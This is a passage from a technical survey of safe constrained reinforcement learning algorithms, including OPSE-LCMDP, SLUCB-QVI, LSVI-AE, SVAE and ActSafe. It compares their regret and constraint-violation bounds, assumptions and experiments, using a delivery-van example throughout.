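| 2 | −0.85 | 0.02% |

Raising λ shifts the van from exploring to being cautious. The example holds the three estimates fixed, but in the algorithm they also change with λ, because they depend on what the van will do on later legs. The software therefore works backwards from the last leg, as in ordinary backward induction.

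If the van always takes the action with the highest score, it switches abruptly at the critical λ, and softmax avoids this. Softmax policies are also easier to analyse. The same data determine both the estimates and the policy, so the proof has to cover every policy the algorithm could produce. With softmax, nearly equal scores give nearly equal policies, so a finite grid of policies can approximate all of them.

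### Finding λ by bisection

Before each episode, the software does the following:

1. It computes the policy for the largest allowed value of λ. If even that policy's pessimistic utility is below 7, the van drives the main road.
2. Otherwise, it computes the policy for λ = 0. If that policy's pessimistic utility is at least 7, the van drives it.
3. Otherwise, it tries the midpoint between the two values. If the midpoint's policy passes the test, the midpoint becomes the new upper end, and if not, it becomes the new lower end. The software repeats this step a fixed number of times.
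4. The van drives the policy for the final upper end.

The upper end always passes the test, so with high probability every policy the van follows is safe. A poor search would reduce the reward but would not make the van exceed the budget.

Utility can only rise as λ rises if the estimates are exact, but it can fall when they come from regression, because regression can predict a negative future value even when every value in the data is positive. The hard part of the proof is therefore showing that the largest λ passes the test once the agent has learned enough about the safe policy. Kitamura and colleagues place the estimated utility between the true utilities of two slightly different problems and show that the constraint holds throughout that range. The largest λ must outweigh any total of rewards and uncertainty terms, so it is of order dH⁴/ξ², or 7,500 for the van.

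So the van drives the main road on at most about d³H⁴/ξ² days, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is 67,500 days for three features. The software never has to evaluate the main road itself, whereas in OptPess-LP it does.

The search has to be very precise. In the worst case, a small change in λ can change the estimated utility by about (KH)^H times as much, because each leg magnifies the change from the leg after it. For a million days with ten legs, that factor is 10⁷⁰, but it takes only about 230 halvings to shrink an interval by that much. The number of policy evaluations per day is of order H, up to logarithmic factors.

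Each evaluation takes longer as training goes on, although its running time does not depend on S. The regression uses the value of every state in which the van has ended a leg, so by day one million each evaluation covers about ten million visited states.

### Why the Lagrangian argument fails, and what replaces it

Adding λ times utility to the reward resembles the usual Lagrangian method, which relies on strong duality. Strong duality holds because an even mixture of two policies has the average of their expected utilities.

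Clipping can make the pessimistic utility of a combination of two policies differ from the average of their pessimistic utilities. Suppose that two policies behave alike until the van leaves the harbour, and that their estimated utilities for the rest of the day are 1 and 5. With a margin of 3, the pessimistic utilities are −2 and 2, and clipping raises the −2 to 0, so they average 1. A policy that chooses evenly between the two continuations has an estimated utility of 3, and subtracting the margin leaves 0. Because of this difference, the theory no longer guarantees that the best λ solves the constrained problem. A linear program over visit frequencies fails for the same reason, as with truncation in OptCMDP-bonus.

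Kitamura and colleagues' proof requires only a policy whose optimistic total, meaning its optimistic reward plus its uncertainty term, is at least the reward of the best safe policy π*, so they do not try to solve the constrained problem exactly. They compare this policy with a mixture of π* and the known safe policy, as in the bandit proof.

- The mixture has an optimistic total of at least R(π*) and a pessimistic utility of at least 7.
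- In every state, softmax gives the highest possible average score, apart from a small bonus for randomising. The total score of the policy the van drives is therefore at least that of the mixture.
- Subtracting the utility part from both scores shows that the optimistic total of the van's policy is at least R(π*) minus λ × (U − 7), where U is the policy's pessimistic utility.
- If λ is zero, the last term disappears. If not, the two ends of the search interval lie just either side of the limit, so U is almost exactly 7 and the term is negligible.

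The remaining regret is the sum of the forecasting errors, as in earlier proofs, plus the loss from randomising. That loss is at most κH·ln A per day, and the algorithm sets κ in proportion to 1/√K, so its total over K days grows no faster than √K.

### The bound and the cost of avoiding violations

With high probability, every policy that OPSE-LCMDP plays is safe, and its regret is at most of order

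H²√(d³K) + d³H⁴/ξ² + (H⁴/ξ)√(d⁵K),

up to logarithmic factors. The first term is the bound for LSVI-UCB, a standard algorithm for linear problems without a constraint. The second comes from the days on the safe policy. It looks too small by a factor of H, because the proof allows d³H⁴/ξ² such days and each can lose up to H in reward. The third term, which the paper also writes as ξ⁻¹√(d⁵H⁸K), dominates in long runs.

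The constraint thus multiplies the leading term by dH²/ξ, or 150 for the van with three features. The bound is about 78,000√K, which becomes informative after roughly 61 million days. That is about 800 times sooner than the DOPE+ bound with 10,000 states. But with ten legs and two actions, the OPSE-LCMDP bound is lower than the DOPE+ bound only above about 350 states for three features, or 7,000 for ten. For the original five districts, d would be SA = 10 and the DOPE+ bound would be about 1,400 times lower.

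Kitamura and colleagues say that the extra factor of dH² may be partly avoidable, but that they would need a lower bound for their setting to judge this. Some form of the 1/ξ factor seems unavoidable here too, because the three-action problems in Zuo and Stradi's lower bound can be written as linear problems with very few features.

An agent that is allowed to exceed the budget while learning can avoid the factor. Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff (2024), in *Towards Achieving Sub-linear Regret and Hard Constraint Violation in Model-free RL*, use optimistic estimates for both reward and utility, as OptCMDP does. Their algorithm needs no safe policy or safety gap and does not assume that a strictly safe policy exists. Their earlier method, in *Provably Efficient Model-Free Constrained RL with Linear Function Approximation* (2022), changed λ only at the end of each episode and bounded net violation. The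 2024 algorithm instead searches for a suitable λ before each episode, raising it from zero in small steps until the optimistic utility meets the limit or λ reaches √K.

The cap of √K is high enough to keep the shortfall in utility small. At the cap, a shortfall of x lowers the score by x√K, and the reward gained in exchange cannot exceed H. The shortfall in the optimistic estimate is therefore at most about H/√K, or 0.01 for a million ten-leg days.

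The table compares the two guarantees for a van with three features, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| | Kitamura and colleagues | Ghosh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | (1/ξ)√(d⁵H⁸K), or 78,000√K | √(d³H⁴K), or 520√K |
| Strong violation | None | √(d³H⁴K), or 520√K |
| Known in advance | A safe policy and its gap | Neither |
| Policy evaluations per episode | Of order H | Of order K^H |

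The last row shows the drawback of searching in small steps. The estimated utility can be extremely sensitive to λ, so the theory requires steps too small to skip the right value. According to Kitamura and colleagues, the search takes K^H evaluations, which for a million ten-leg days is 10⁶⁰ before each day's drive. Ghosh and colleagues use much larger steps in practice and report that these work well, but their theorem does not cover steps that large.

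In the tabular case, a refined version of the OPSE-LCMDP analysis gives the same bound as OptCMDP for both regret and strong violation. This partly answers the question Efroni and colleagues raised about Lagrangian methods. Adjusting λ can limit strong violation to order √K if the algorithm finds the right value before it acts, at least when computing time is unlimited.

Two newer methods for linear problems also limit strong violation but do not rule it out. *Towards Achieving Optimal Strong Regret and Constraint Violation*, presented at ICML 2026, introduces APMPO, which learns from features without building a model of the environment. Its guarantee is close to the best possible rate when a safety margin exists, and strong regret and violation still grow more slowly than K when none is assumed. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) first bounds net violation. An extension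 also bounds strong violation by making the multiplier respond only to estimated excesses, so a cautious episode cannot lower it.

### Experiments on small problems

Kitamura and colleagues compared OPSE-LCMDP with DOPE and the 2024 algorithm of Ghosh and colleagues on three kinds of problem, all with four steps per episode, and averaged ten runs of each.

| Problem | Size | Minimum utility, as a share of the highest possible |
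|---|---|---|
| Random tabular problem | 5 states, 3 actions | 60% |
| Video streaming, as in the DOPE tests but with a smaller buffer | 6 states, 2 actions | 60% |
| Random linear problem | 100 states, 3 actions, 5 features | 68% |

In the linear problem, each combination of state and action was a random blend of five kinds, like the blends of driving in the van example.

OPSE-LCMDP never violated the constraint in any of the tests, and its regret grew more slowly than the number of episodes. It stopped using the safe policy after about 10,000 episodes. Ghosh and colleagues' algorithm also had slowly growing regret, but its constraint violation kept rising. DOPE was safe in the two smaller problems.

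Kitamura and colleagues did not run DOPE on the linear problem. DOPE's linear program would have had 120,000 unknowns and at least as many constraints, so writing out the constraints would take more than 10 billion numbers. Most of those numbers would be zero, and a solver that skips zeros might solve one such program, but DOPE would need to solve one before every episode. All the experiments they ran took less than 30 minutes on eight ordinary processors.

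The bonuses were much smaller than the theory requires. In the five-state problem, the multiplier on the margins was 1, but the theorem requires at least 20 before logarithmic factors. The weight on the uncertainty term was also 1, with no factor of 1/ξ. The zero violation in these runs is therefore evidence about a tuned version of the algorithm. The method is also meant for problems with far more than a hundred states. They kept the problem that small so that they could compute the best safe policy and measure regret exactly.

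Ghosh and colleagues had tested their algorithm on a simulated problem in ten runs of 300,000 episodes, each ten steps long. After about 150,000 episodes, it settled on policies that met the constraint. Their 2022 method and OptPess-PrimalDual earned slightly more reward but still broke the constraint at the end. These runs used the larger steps for λ and described the problem much as a tabular method would, so they test the search for λ more than the use of features.

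### What OPSE-LCMDP assumes

OPSE-LCMDP can handle only one constraint. If the van had limits on both hard braking and fuel, λ would be a pair of numbers. Halving an interval would no longer work, because raising the multiplier for fuel might push the van onto roads where it brakes more often. Kitamura and colleagues leave an efficient and safe method for several constraints to future work.

Every episode must also start in the same state. The limit on how many days the agent spends on the safe policy depends on how well it knows that policy's route from the start, and a new starting point would mean a new route. A start drawn from fixed probabilities could be treated as an extra first leg, but the proof does not cover starts that vary arbitrarily, such as a depot that changes with each day's orders.

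The agent knows the rewards and utilities in advance and learns only the transitions. Kitamura and colleagues say that extending the method to unknown rewards and utilities is straightforward. The agent must also know a safe policy in advance, for the same reasons as in OptPess-LP.

The linear model is the most demanding assumption. Every list of next-state probabilities on a given leg must be a combination of the same d lists, which rules out many simple problems. Suppose the state includes the van's battery level, measured in 100 steps, and each leg uses exactly one step of charge. Vans with different charge end up in different states, so the model needs nearly 100 features to describe this exactly.

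If the features fit only approximately, the safety guarantee no longer holds. In the ten-leg example, the shortcut has a 0.7 probability of hard braking and the main road 0.1. Suppose the features leave out parked cars, for example, and the closest fit gives the shortcut 0.6. Each shortcut then seems to add 0.5 to the day's cost instead of 0.6, so the software eventually settles on four shortcuts a day, with a true expected cost of 3.4. More driving would not correct this, because the margins shrink as data accumulate, whether or not the model is right. The software would keep choosing a policy whose expected cost is over budget every day, while allowing less and less for error.

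## Constraints on every single step

OPSE-LCMDP, like the other algorithms that are safe in every episode, limits a policy's expected total cost over the episode. The van may therefore take a risky road on one leg if it drives carefully on the rest. A step-wise constraint, also called an instantaneous constraint, instead requires the expected cost of every action to stay within a fixed limit, whatever the other steps cost.

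Suppose the limit is 0.3 per leg. The total over ten legs is then at most 3, so any policy that meets the limit also meets the van's old budget. But the best deterministic policy under the budget, which earns 6.5, breaks the limit because it takes three shortcuts that each have an expected cost of 0.7. Under the step-wise limit, the van has to stay on the main road and earns 5.

### When the stricter rule fits

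Kitamura and colleagues give the example of a drone, which may draw a lot of power briefly but must not empty its battery. Suppose the battery holds 100 units, and a ten-leg flight uses 30 on one climb and 6 on each of the other nine legs. The flight uses 84 units and is safe. A step-wise limit could protect the battery on its own only if it were at most 10 units per leg, which would forbid the climb, so the drone needs a limit on the running total of energy used.

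Collisions are different, because careful driving on nine legs does not undo a crash on the tenth. If a collision has a cost of 1, a budget of 0.01 a day lets the van take the whole day's risk on one leg outside a school. A limit of 0.001 per leg allows the same daily total but caps each leg at a tenth of it. Both limits apply to averages, so neither rules out a collision.

A step-wise limit also makes planning easier. Each state has its own list of allowed actions at each step, and the list does not depend on the cost of the rest of the policy. Backward induction therefore works again, without a linear program or a multiplier λ, and some deterministic policy is optimal. But the agent does not know which actions are on the lists.

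### SLUCB-QVI: moving outwards from a safe action

Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, assume that the agent knows one safe action in every state and that action's cost. Their algorithm, SLUCB-QVI, describes actions by features, as OPSE-LCMDP does, so that experience in one state carries over to others. Before each episode it works back from the last step. In every state it certifies the actions whose pessimistic cost is within the limit, and estimates an optimistic value for each. The agent then takes the certified action with the highest optimistic value. At least one action is always certified, because the agent already knows the safe action's cost and adds no margin to it.

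Suppose the van's software chooses a speed x on each leg, from 0 (known to be safe) to 1. The probability of hard braking is 0.1 + 0.4x and the reward is 0.5 + 0.5x. If the probability of hard braking must stay at or below 0.3, the best safe speed is 0.5. The cost at x = 0 is known, but the software has to estimate the slope of 0.4, so its uncertainty about the cost is proportional to x. If its estimate of the slope is right but has a margin of error of 3.6, it can certify speeds only up to 0.05. With a margin of 0.4 it can certify speeds up to 0.25, and with a margin of 0.1, up to 0.4.

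Driving at x = 0 gives no information about the slope. A trip at 0.4 gives 64 times as much information as a trip at 0.05, so learning speeds up as the certified range grows.

As in the bandit case, an agent that does not know what its safe actions cost can first play each one to estimate the step gap g, the limit minus the safe action's cost. For a gap of 0.2 and K of a million, the formula from Amani and colleagues requires between 5,500 and 22,000 plays.

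### Why the agent needs intermediate actions

This gradual expansion requires actions between the safe one and the best one. Suppose the van can choose only between the main road and a shortcut, and their features have nothing in common. Trips on the main road then give no information about the shortcut, whose pessimistic cost stays above the limit. If the shortcut is safe and has a higher reward, the van still never takes it, and regret grows in proportion to K.

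SLUCB-QVI therefore needs star-convex action sets, meaning that every point on the straight line between the safe action's features and any available action's features must also be the features of some available action. The van's speeds meet this condition, but its two roads do not.

Amani and colleagues also give a randomised version, RSLUCB-QVI, that needs no such condition. It limits the expected cost of the agent's random choice at each step, so randomising between actions takes the place of the missing line between them. Under a limit of 0.3, the van can take the shortcut with probability one third on every leg. This earns 6.67, as much as the best policy under the daily budget, but a pedestrian on the shortcut still faces a braking probability of 0.7.

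RSLUCB-QVI was tested on Frozen Lake, a standard problem in which an agent crosses a slippery grid. The cost of a move was its probability of ending on a dangerous square, and the limit was 0.1, so an agent could meet the constraint at every step and still fail. RSLUCB-QVI's success rate was similar to that of an earlier method in which a teacher steps in to prevent unsafe actions.

### Restoring optimism

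The software may not have certified the best safe action yet, so SLUCB-QVI uses an enlarged reward bonus, as the bandit algorithms do.

Let w be the cost margin of the best safe action. As in the bandit proof, the software is sure to certify the point a fraction α = g/(g + 2w) of the way from the safe action to the best one. Unlike in the bandit case, the choice also affects later rewards, so stopping short of the best action can lose up to (1 − α)H. This equals 2H/g times αw, the cost margin at that point. A bonus of 2H/g times the cost margin covers this loss, and one additional margin covers errors in the value estimate.

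The total factor is 2H/g + 1, or 101 for the van with a step gap of 0.2. SLUCB-QVI's regret bound is this factor times √(d³H⁴K), the bound for learning without a constraint. With three features, the constraint raises the bound from about 520√K to about 52,000√K. With high probability, no action in any episode exceeds the limit.

In simulations with 5 features, 3 steps and 10,000 episodes, SLUCB-QVI never broke the constraint. An unconstrained algorithm that subtracted a multiple of the cost from the reward broke it less often as the multiple rose, but also earned less reward. The test problems had action sets made of 100 line segments, because finding the best action certified as safe can otherwise be intractable.

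### A mistake in the proof, and a car that has to merge

In *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints*, Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found an error in SLUCB-QVI's regret proof. The proof, like the one for OPSE-LCMDP, relies on a finite grid, which here covers every value estimate the algorithm could produce. Amani and colleagues took the grid's size from a result for problems where the agent always chooses from the same actions. In SLUCB-QVI the certified actions change with the data, so a tiny change in an estimated cost can remove an action and make a state's value jump. The safety guarantee still holds because it depends only on the cost margins.

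Star-convexity also repairs the proof, because a slight change in the estimated slope then changes the van's highest certified speed only slightly. The corrected bound has an extra factor of √log(1/g). Roknilamouki and colleagues also apply the enlarged bonus only to the cost margin, which is smaller than the margin on future rewards. Their factor is 1 + 1/g, or 6 for the van instead of 101, so the bound falls to about 3,100√K, ignoring constants and logarithms.

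Their second algorithm, NCS-LSVI, is for problems without star-convex sets. A car approaching a junction can slow down to let another car pass or accelerate to merge ahead of it, but a speed in between would cause a collision. Suppose the available speeds run from 0 to 1/3 and from 2/3 to 1. If the estimated safe limit moves from just above 2/3 to just below, the highest certified speed drops from about 2/3 to 1/3. In their example of this kind, the grid needs at least as many entries as there are states.

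NCS-LSVI replaces star-convexity with two local conditions. In every state, the agent must be able to make any small change to the safe action, up to a distance ε in feature space. From any action with a cost within ι of the limit, the agent must also be able to move along the line towards the safe action until the cost is ι below the limit.

The agent first plays random small variations on the safe action, which are certain to be safe. After this phase the software can certify every action that is at least ι below the limit, so later changes in the estimates affect only actions close to it. There the second condition keeps the changes small. The phase adds a term of order 1/(ε²ι²) to the regret. (The theorem for this algorithm also prints an extra factor of H on the √K term, which the abstract does not have.)

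With three features, ε and ι of 0.1, and K of a million, the paper's formula gives a phase of about 32 million days. In a simulated merging task, 2,000 episodes were enough for regret to grow more slowly than the number of episodes, and the agent never broke its constraint, which was to stay in lane. A separate, already trained module prevented collisions, so the test does not show that an agent can learn collision avoidance safely.

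### States that are unsafe because of where they lead

All of these algorithms assume that every state has a safe action. Suppose instead that the harbour is flooded and every road out of it exceeds the limit. A bridge elsewhere in town has a very low cost but leads to the harbour one time in a hundred. The van could take the bridge without exceeding the limit and then have no safe choice on the next leg.

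Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, handle such cases with LSVI-NEW. Their limit applies to each transition, so an action is safe only if every possible result is within the limit. The algorithm certifies an action if two conditions hold:

- The pessimistic cost is within the limit for every next state that the action can lead to.
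- Each of those next states has a certified action on the next step.

It checks these conditions from the last step backwards. If it cannot certify any road out of the harbour on leg 9, it rejects the bridge on leg 8. If the bridge is the only way off an island, it also rejects every road to the island on leg 7. These rejections do not depend on how likely the traveller is to reach the harbour, provided the probability is not zero.

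The agent must know which next states each action can lead to, though not their probabilities. If its list of next states omits the harbour, the van could end up there, and if the list wrongly includes the harbour, the agent could rule out a good road permanently. The agent must also know a safe subgraph, which is a set of states, actions and transitions that are all within the limit and that the van cannot leave as long as it takes only those actions. Learning starts inside this subgraph, with a phase whose length is of order √K.

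Exploration is also harder, because uncertainty about one leg can rule out a good choice on another. The van may have to avoid the first road even when its cost is known exactly, because the software has not certified the roads that follow. LSVI-NEW therefore adds bonuses for uncertainty about the current transition, later transitions and the first step.

Shi and colleagues also assume a form of star-convexity, and that similar actions bring similar rewards and lead to similar later choices. Without the similarity assumption, a certified action close to the best one could still send the van somewhere much worse. Their algorithm's regret is of the same order as SLUCB-QVI's, but their gap is smaller when an action's possible results differ in cost. They prove that any safe algorithm must have regret of at least order dH√K or H/gap², whichever is larger.

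### LSVI-AE: no known safe action

An agent without a known safe action will break the limit at some point. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (Wei, Liu and Ying, AAAI 2024) allows for this and bounds the strong violation, here summed over steps. Its algorithm, LSVI-AE, requires only that every state has some safe action, which the agent has to find.

The algorithm is optimistic about both reward and cost. At each step, the agent chooses the action whose optimistic value, minus Z times the amount by which its optimistic cost exceeds the limit, is highest. An action whose optimistic cost is below the limit gets no bonus. The penalty weight Z never decreases and is at least k on day k.

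By day 1,000, an apparent excess of 0.01 therefore carries a penalty of at least 10 units in the comparison, as much as a full day's reward. The apparent excesses add up to at most 2H²·ln K, or about 2,800 for the van over a million days. The rest of the violation comes from errors in the cost estimates. Wei and colleagues put the total at order H√(dK), although the margins they use seem to give Hd√K. With three features, these come to about 17,000 and 30,000 over the million days.

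LSVI-AE's regret bound is √(d³H⁴K), with no factor for the gap, because the agent does not have to wait until it has certified an action. A comparison table in the paper omits the gap factor from SLUCB-QVI's bound, which makes the two bounds look equal. LSVI-AE's actions also depend on estimated costs, so its regret proof must handle changing choices as carefully as SLUCB-QVI's does.

On Frozen Lake, LSVI-AE earned about as much reward as an unconstrained algorithm while incurring much less cost. A standard method that penalizes cost, but can lower the penalty again after cautious steps, learned little.

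### Learning which routes are safe

LSVI-AE's assumption fails in the flooded harbour, where no action is safe. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* assumes only that some safe policy exists from the starting state. Its algorithm, SVAE, is for tabular problems. Like LSVI-NEW, it defines safe actions backwards, but it limits each action's average cost.

LSVI-NEW avoids an action until the data show that it is safe. SVAE instead keeps an action until the data show that it is unsafe, either because even the optimistic cost exceeds the limit or because the action has led to a state with no candidate actions left. SVAE needs no list of possible next states because it uses the ones the agent has seen.

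On the van's round, the shortcut's cost of 0.7 is 0.4 over the limit. With K = 1,000,000, δ = 0.01 and an accurate estimate, SVAE stops taking the shortcut on a given leg after about 350 trips. Over ten legs, the strong violation is at most about 1,400.

The bridge takes longer to reject. Suppose the harbour has two roads, each with a cost of 0.8. Ruling out each road takes on the order of 1/0.5² = 4 trips, ignoring constants and logarithms, so ruling out both takes 8. The van reaches the harbour on only one bridge trip in a hundred, so rejecting the bridge takes on the order of 800 trips. The identification complexity 𝒞 is the sum of these trip counts over all unsafe actions in states that a safe policy can reach.

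The regret bound also depends on the variance of rewards under safe policies. The constraint can reduce this variance by removing roads with unpredictable results. Let B be the largest number of random branches on any safe route, and let D be the largest difference in expected later reward between the possible next states. The variance due to transitions is at most D²B/4. If B = 2 and D = 1, it is at most 0.5, while the general limit for ten legs is 25.

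In the table, Var\* is the largest variance of total reward under any safe policy. All the bounds hold with high probability and omit logarithmic factors.

| Method | What it assumes | Violation | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLUCB-QVI | Known safe action in every state, star-convex sets | None | (H/g)√(d³H⁴K) |
| LSVI-NEW | Known safe subgraph and possible next states, star-convex sets, similar actions with similar results | None | (H/g)√(d³H⁴K), with the smaller gap |
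| NCS-LSVI | Known safe action in every state, two local conditions | None | (1 + 1/g)√(d³H⁴K) + 1/(ε²ι²) |
| LSVI-AE | An unknown safe action in every state | H√(dK), strong | √(d³H⁴K) |
| SVAE | An unknown safe policy from the start | H√(SAK) + S²AH², strong | √(SAHK·Var\*) + S√(AH³·min(K, 𝒞)) + S²AH² |

SVAE's regret bound can use the variance the agent encountered before its first unsafe action in each episode, if that gives a smaller total. If every cost above the limit exceeds it by at least Δ, the violation bound becomes SAH/Δ + S²AH², which grows only logarithmically with K.

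When safe policies have no variance, the regret also stops growing like √K. If the van visits the districts in a fixed order and each road's reward is fixed, 𝒞 is 62.5 and the regret bound is about 6,800 for a run of any length. The worst-case bound for SVAE is about 224√K plus 5,000, or 229,000 over a million days. Both bounds are loose here because the forbidden shortcut earns more than the main road, so regret is negative on days when the van takes it.

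A lower bound shows that the first term is the best possible up to logarithmic factors. The term for finding unsafe actions must also appear in some form, but its upper bound is H√S times its lower bound, or about 22 times for the van.

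## ActSafe: learned models and continuous control

The algorithms for linear problems need a list of features designed in advance, which is rarely available for robots. A car's position, speed and heading are all continuous, and the effect of turning the wheel changes with speed and grip. An agent can instead learn a statistical model of how the car moves and keep track of where that model is unreliable.

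Much of the theory uses a Gaussian process, which gives a prediction and an error bar at every point. The error bar is narrow near points the agent has tried and widens with distance. The designer chooses a kernel, a formula for how much a measurement at one point reveals about another. The theory assumes that the kernel suits the true function and that there is a known limit on how irregular the function is. Under these assumptions, the true function lies within a known multiple of the error bars everywhere with high probability.

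### SafeOpt and the settings it cannot reach

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) applied this to single-step problems. In each round its algorithm, SafeOpt, picks a setting and observes a noisy score. The same score measures reward and safety, and the true score of every setting the algorithm tries must be above a threshold. In one application, the setting is a pattern of electrical stimulation for rats with spinal injuries, where bad patterns are often painful, and the score is the muscle response.

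SafeOpt needs at least one setting that is known to be safe, and a limit on how fast the score can change between neighbouring settings. Suppose a dial runs from 0 to 15, the score must be at least 4, and it changes by at most 1 per unit of the dial. The agent starts at setting 2. Once the agent has established that the score there is at least 6, every setting from 0 to 4 must be safe. If it then tries setting 4 and finds a score of at least 6.5, the settings up to 6.5 are safe too.

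SafeOpt considers certified settings that might have the best score and those where a high score would prove that new settings are safe. It tries the one with the widest error bar. Sui and colleagues compared it with Safe-UCB, which always takes the certified setting with the highest optimistic score. In simulations on 100 random functions, Safe-UCB sometimes got stuck because its rule does not favor low-scoring settings at the edge of the safe set. The safe bandit algorithms enlarge their reward bonuses because optimism about reward alone does not expand the safe set.

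SafeOpt can still miss the best setting. Suppose the safety threshold is 4, and the score peaks at 7 on setting 4, falls to 4 on setting 7 and 3 on setting 8, then rises to 4 on setting 9 and 9 on setting 14. Setting 7 only just meets the threshold, so the agent can't use it to show that any setting beyond it is safe. The agent therefore never crosses the dip, even with perfect measurements. For this reason, Sui and colleagues prove convergence only to the best setting the agent can reach through a chain of steps that it can show are safe. *GoSafe* (2021) extends SafeOpt to try to find the global optimum.

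They also describe a variant that certifies a setting when the bottom of its own error bar is above the threshold. This variant could cross the dip if measurements on one side narrowed the error bars on the other, but its safety then depends more heavily on the kernel being correct.

### How ActSafe explores

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija et al., 2024; published at ICLR 2025) extends the idea from single settings to whole policies. It assumes that the next state is an unknown function of the current state and action, plus Gaussian noise. The agent knows the reward and cost of every state and action, and a policy's expected total cost over H steps must be at most τ.

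The software fits Gaussian processes to the unknown function. Every version of the dynamics within the error bars counts as a plausible model, and a policy's pessimistic cost is its highest expected cost under any of them. Training then has two phases:

1. For K₀ episodes, the agent ignores the reward. It follows the certified policy whose predicted path has the largest total of error bars under some plausible model.
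2. After that, it looks for reward among the certified policies.

Suppose two policies are certified as safe, and the error bars add up to 0.2 along the first policy's path and 1.5 along the second's. In its first phase, ActSafe follows the second policy, even if it earns no reward. ActSafe is therefore optimistic in this phase about how much the agent might learn, and it is pessimistic about cost in the same way as the earlier algorithms.

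The certified set starts with policies that are known to be safe. A new policy joins when the pessimistic cost of some certified policy, plus a distance between the two policies, is at most τ. The distance is an upper limit on how much their true costs can differ. If the actions of the two policies differ by x at a step, that step adds

L_c·x + H·C_max·L_f·x/σ,

where C_max is the largest cost of a step, L_c and L_f limit how fast the cost and the dynamics change, and σ is the size of the noise. Both terms have caps that matter only when x is large.

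These distances allow only small changes. With ten steps, a largest cost of 1, L_c = L_f = 1 and σ = 0.1, two policies that differ by x at every step are 10 × (x + 100x) = 1,010x apart. If the old policy has a pessimistic cost of 1 and the budget is 3, a new policy can differ from it by only about 0.002 at each step. Changing the action by 1 would take about 500 expansions if the gap between the pessimistic cost and the budget stayed the same.

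### What the theorem promises

The theorem relies on the kernel assumption above and also assumes that the dynamics and the cost change at a limited rate, that the noise is Gaussian, that every policy is continuous, and that the agent starts with at least one safe policy. Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that ActSafe plays has an expected cost within the budget.

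The safety proof works by induction. The true dynamics are among the plausible models, so a certified policy's pessimistic cost is at least its true cost. A new policy's true cost can exceed its certified neighbour's by at most the distance between them, so the new policy's true cost is also at most τ.

After the first phase, the agent can return a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best policy that J expansions could reach. The required K₀ grows at least in proportion to (J + 1)H⁶/ε². When H is ten steps, H⁶ is a million, and when H is 1,000 steps, it is 10¹⁸. The proof also includes a factor of 1/σ⁴, equal to 10,000 when σ is 0.1, that the printed theorem omits. The theorem gives no guarantee about the reward earned during the first phase.

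Like SafeOpt, ActSafe may never reach some safe policies, because it uses deterministic policies and moves between them gradually. An agent with a budget on expected cost could instead try any policy with a small enough probability and otherwise follow a known safe policy, as S-OPS does. This would let it reach safe policies that gradual moves would miss. For an expensive robot, though, missing the best policy may be better than occasionally running one that could wreck it.

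### From the theorem to neural networks

As and colleagues say the idealised algorithm is difficult to implement, partly because the distance between two policies is an average over the real dynamics, which the agent does not know. They therefore replace the expanding set with a direct test that admits any policy whose pessimistic cost is at most τ.

The definitions do not imply ActSafe's claim that this direct test admits only policies in the original set, because a policy could pass the test while being far from every certified policy. The test is still safe because the pessimistic cost is at least the true cost whenever the true dynamics are among the plausible models. However, the proof that the agent eventually finds a good policy does not automatically carry over to the test.

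The experiments on small problems still use Gaussian processes, but they approximate the direct test. The software simulates random paths, takes the highest cost among them as the pessimistic cost, and applies a large penalty if that cost exceeds the budget. A finite number of random paths can miss the worst case.

For control from camera images, the software departs further from the theorem.

| Part of the method | Version in the theorem | Neural-network version |
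|---|---|---|
| Model of the dynamics | Gaussian process with valid error bars | Several neural networks, with their disagreement as the error bar |
| Pessimistic cost | Highest cost under any plausible model | Predicted cost plus λ times the disagreement, where λ is a tuned number |
| Starting knowledge | A set of safe policies | 200,000 steps of data collected without a penalty for cost |
| Choice of policy | Exact solution | Gradient steps on a policy with 750,000 parameters |
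| Guarantee | Every policy within budget, with probability 1 − δ | None |

The gradient method, LBSGD, adds a barrier that becomes very steep as the estimated cost approaches the budget. It can keep every update within the constraint if its gradient estimates are unbiased. As and colleagues say they cannot formally meet this condition, so their main safety argument for the neural version is experimental.

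### Was ActSafe safe during training?

With Gaussian process models, ActSafe incurred no cost while exploring in two tasks. In one, the agent had to learn how a pendulum moves without letting its angular speed exceed 6. The cost budget was zero, so any excess counted as a violation. In the other, a cart with a pole attached had to stay near the centre of its track. After ten episodes of exploration, the agent used its model to plan how to swing the pendulum or pole upright. A version of ActSafe that planned with the average prediction did incur cost during exploration, as did OPAX, which explores without a constraint. ActSafe earned less reward than both.

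The neural version was tested in Safety-Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks. A robot sees its surroundings through a camera and has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding hazards. Each episode has 1,000 steps and a cost budget of 25. Training lasted 5,000 episodes, and the first 200 were the warm-up without a penalty for cost. In ten runs of each task, ActSafe violated the constraint much less than the algorithms LAMBDA, BSRP-Lag and CPO, but it earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA.

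The results for the neural version support a claim about average cost after the warm-up, with occasional violations, but not a claim of safety throughout training. The warm-up had no safety protection. Afterwards, the researchers estimated the expected cost from 50 episodes at a time and averaged it over the runs. That average can stay below the budget of 25 while a single run or episode goes well above it. In harder, sparse-reward versions of the tasks, even the measured cost exceeded the budget once, in the goal task.

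Both the barrier and the pessimism seem to matter for safety. When As and colleagues replaced LBSGD with a Lagrangian method and kept the same warm-up, ActSafe no longer met the constraint throughout training. In another test, the agent trained for 300,000 steps in one simulation and moved to another with different motors and floor friction. Without the barrier and the pessimistic cost, the move was not always safe.

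The constraint can also speed up learning. On a cart-and-pole task with sparse rewards, ActSafe learned enough from a million exploration steps to find a good policy. OPAX needed 1.25 million, a difference that As and colleagues attribute to the smaller set of states ActSafe explores.

### SOOPER: starting from a trained policy

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) criticises ActSafe's first phase because the agent has to learn a policy unrelated to its task. The paper's algorithm, SOOPER, starts from a cautious policy trained in a simulator or on recorded data, and falls back on it whenever a new action looks too risky.

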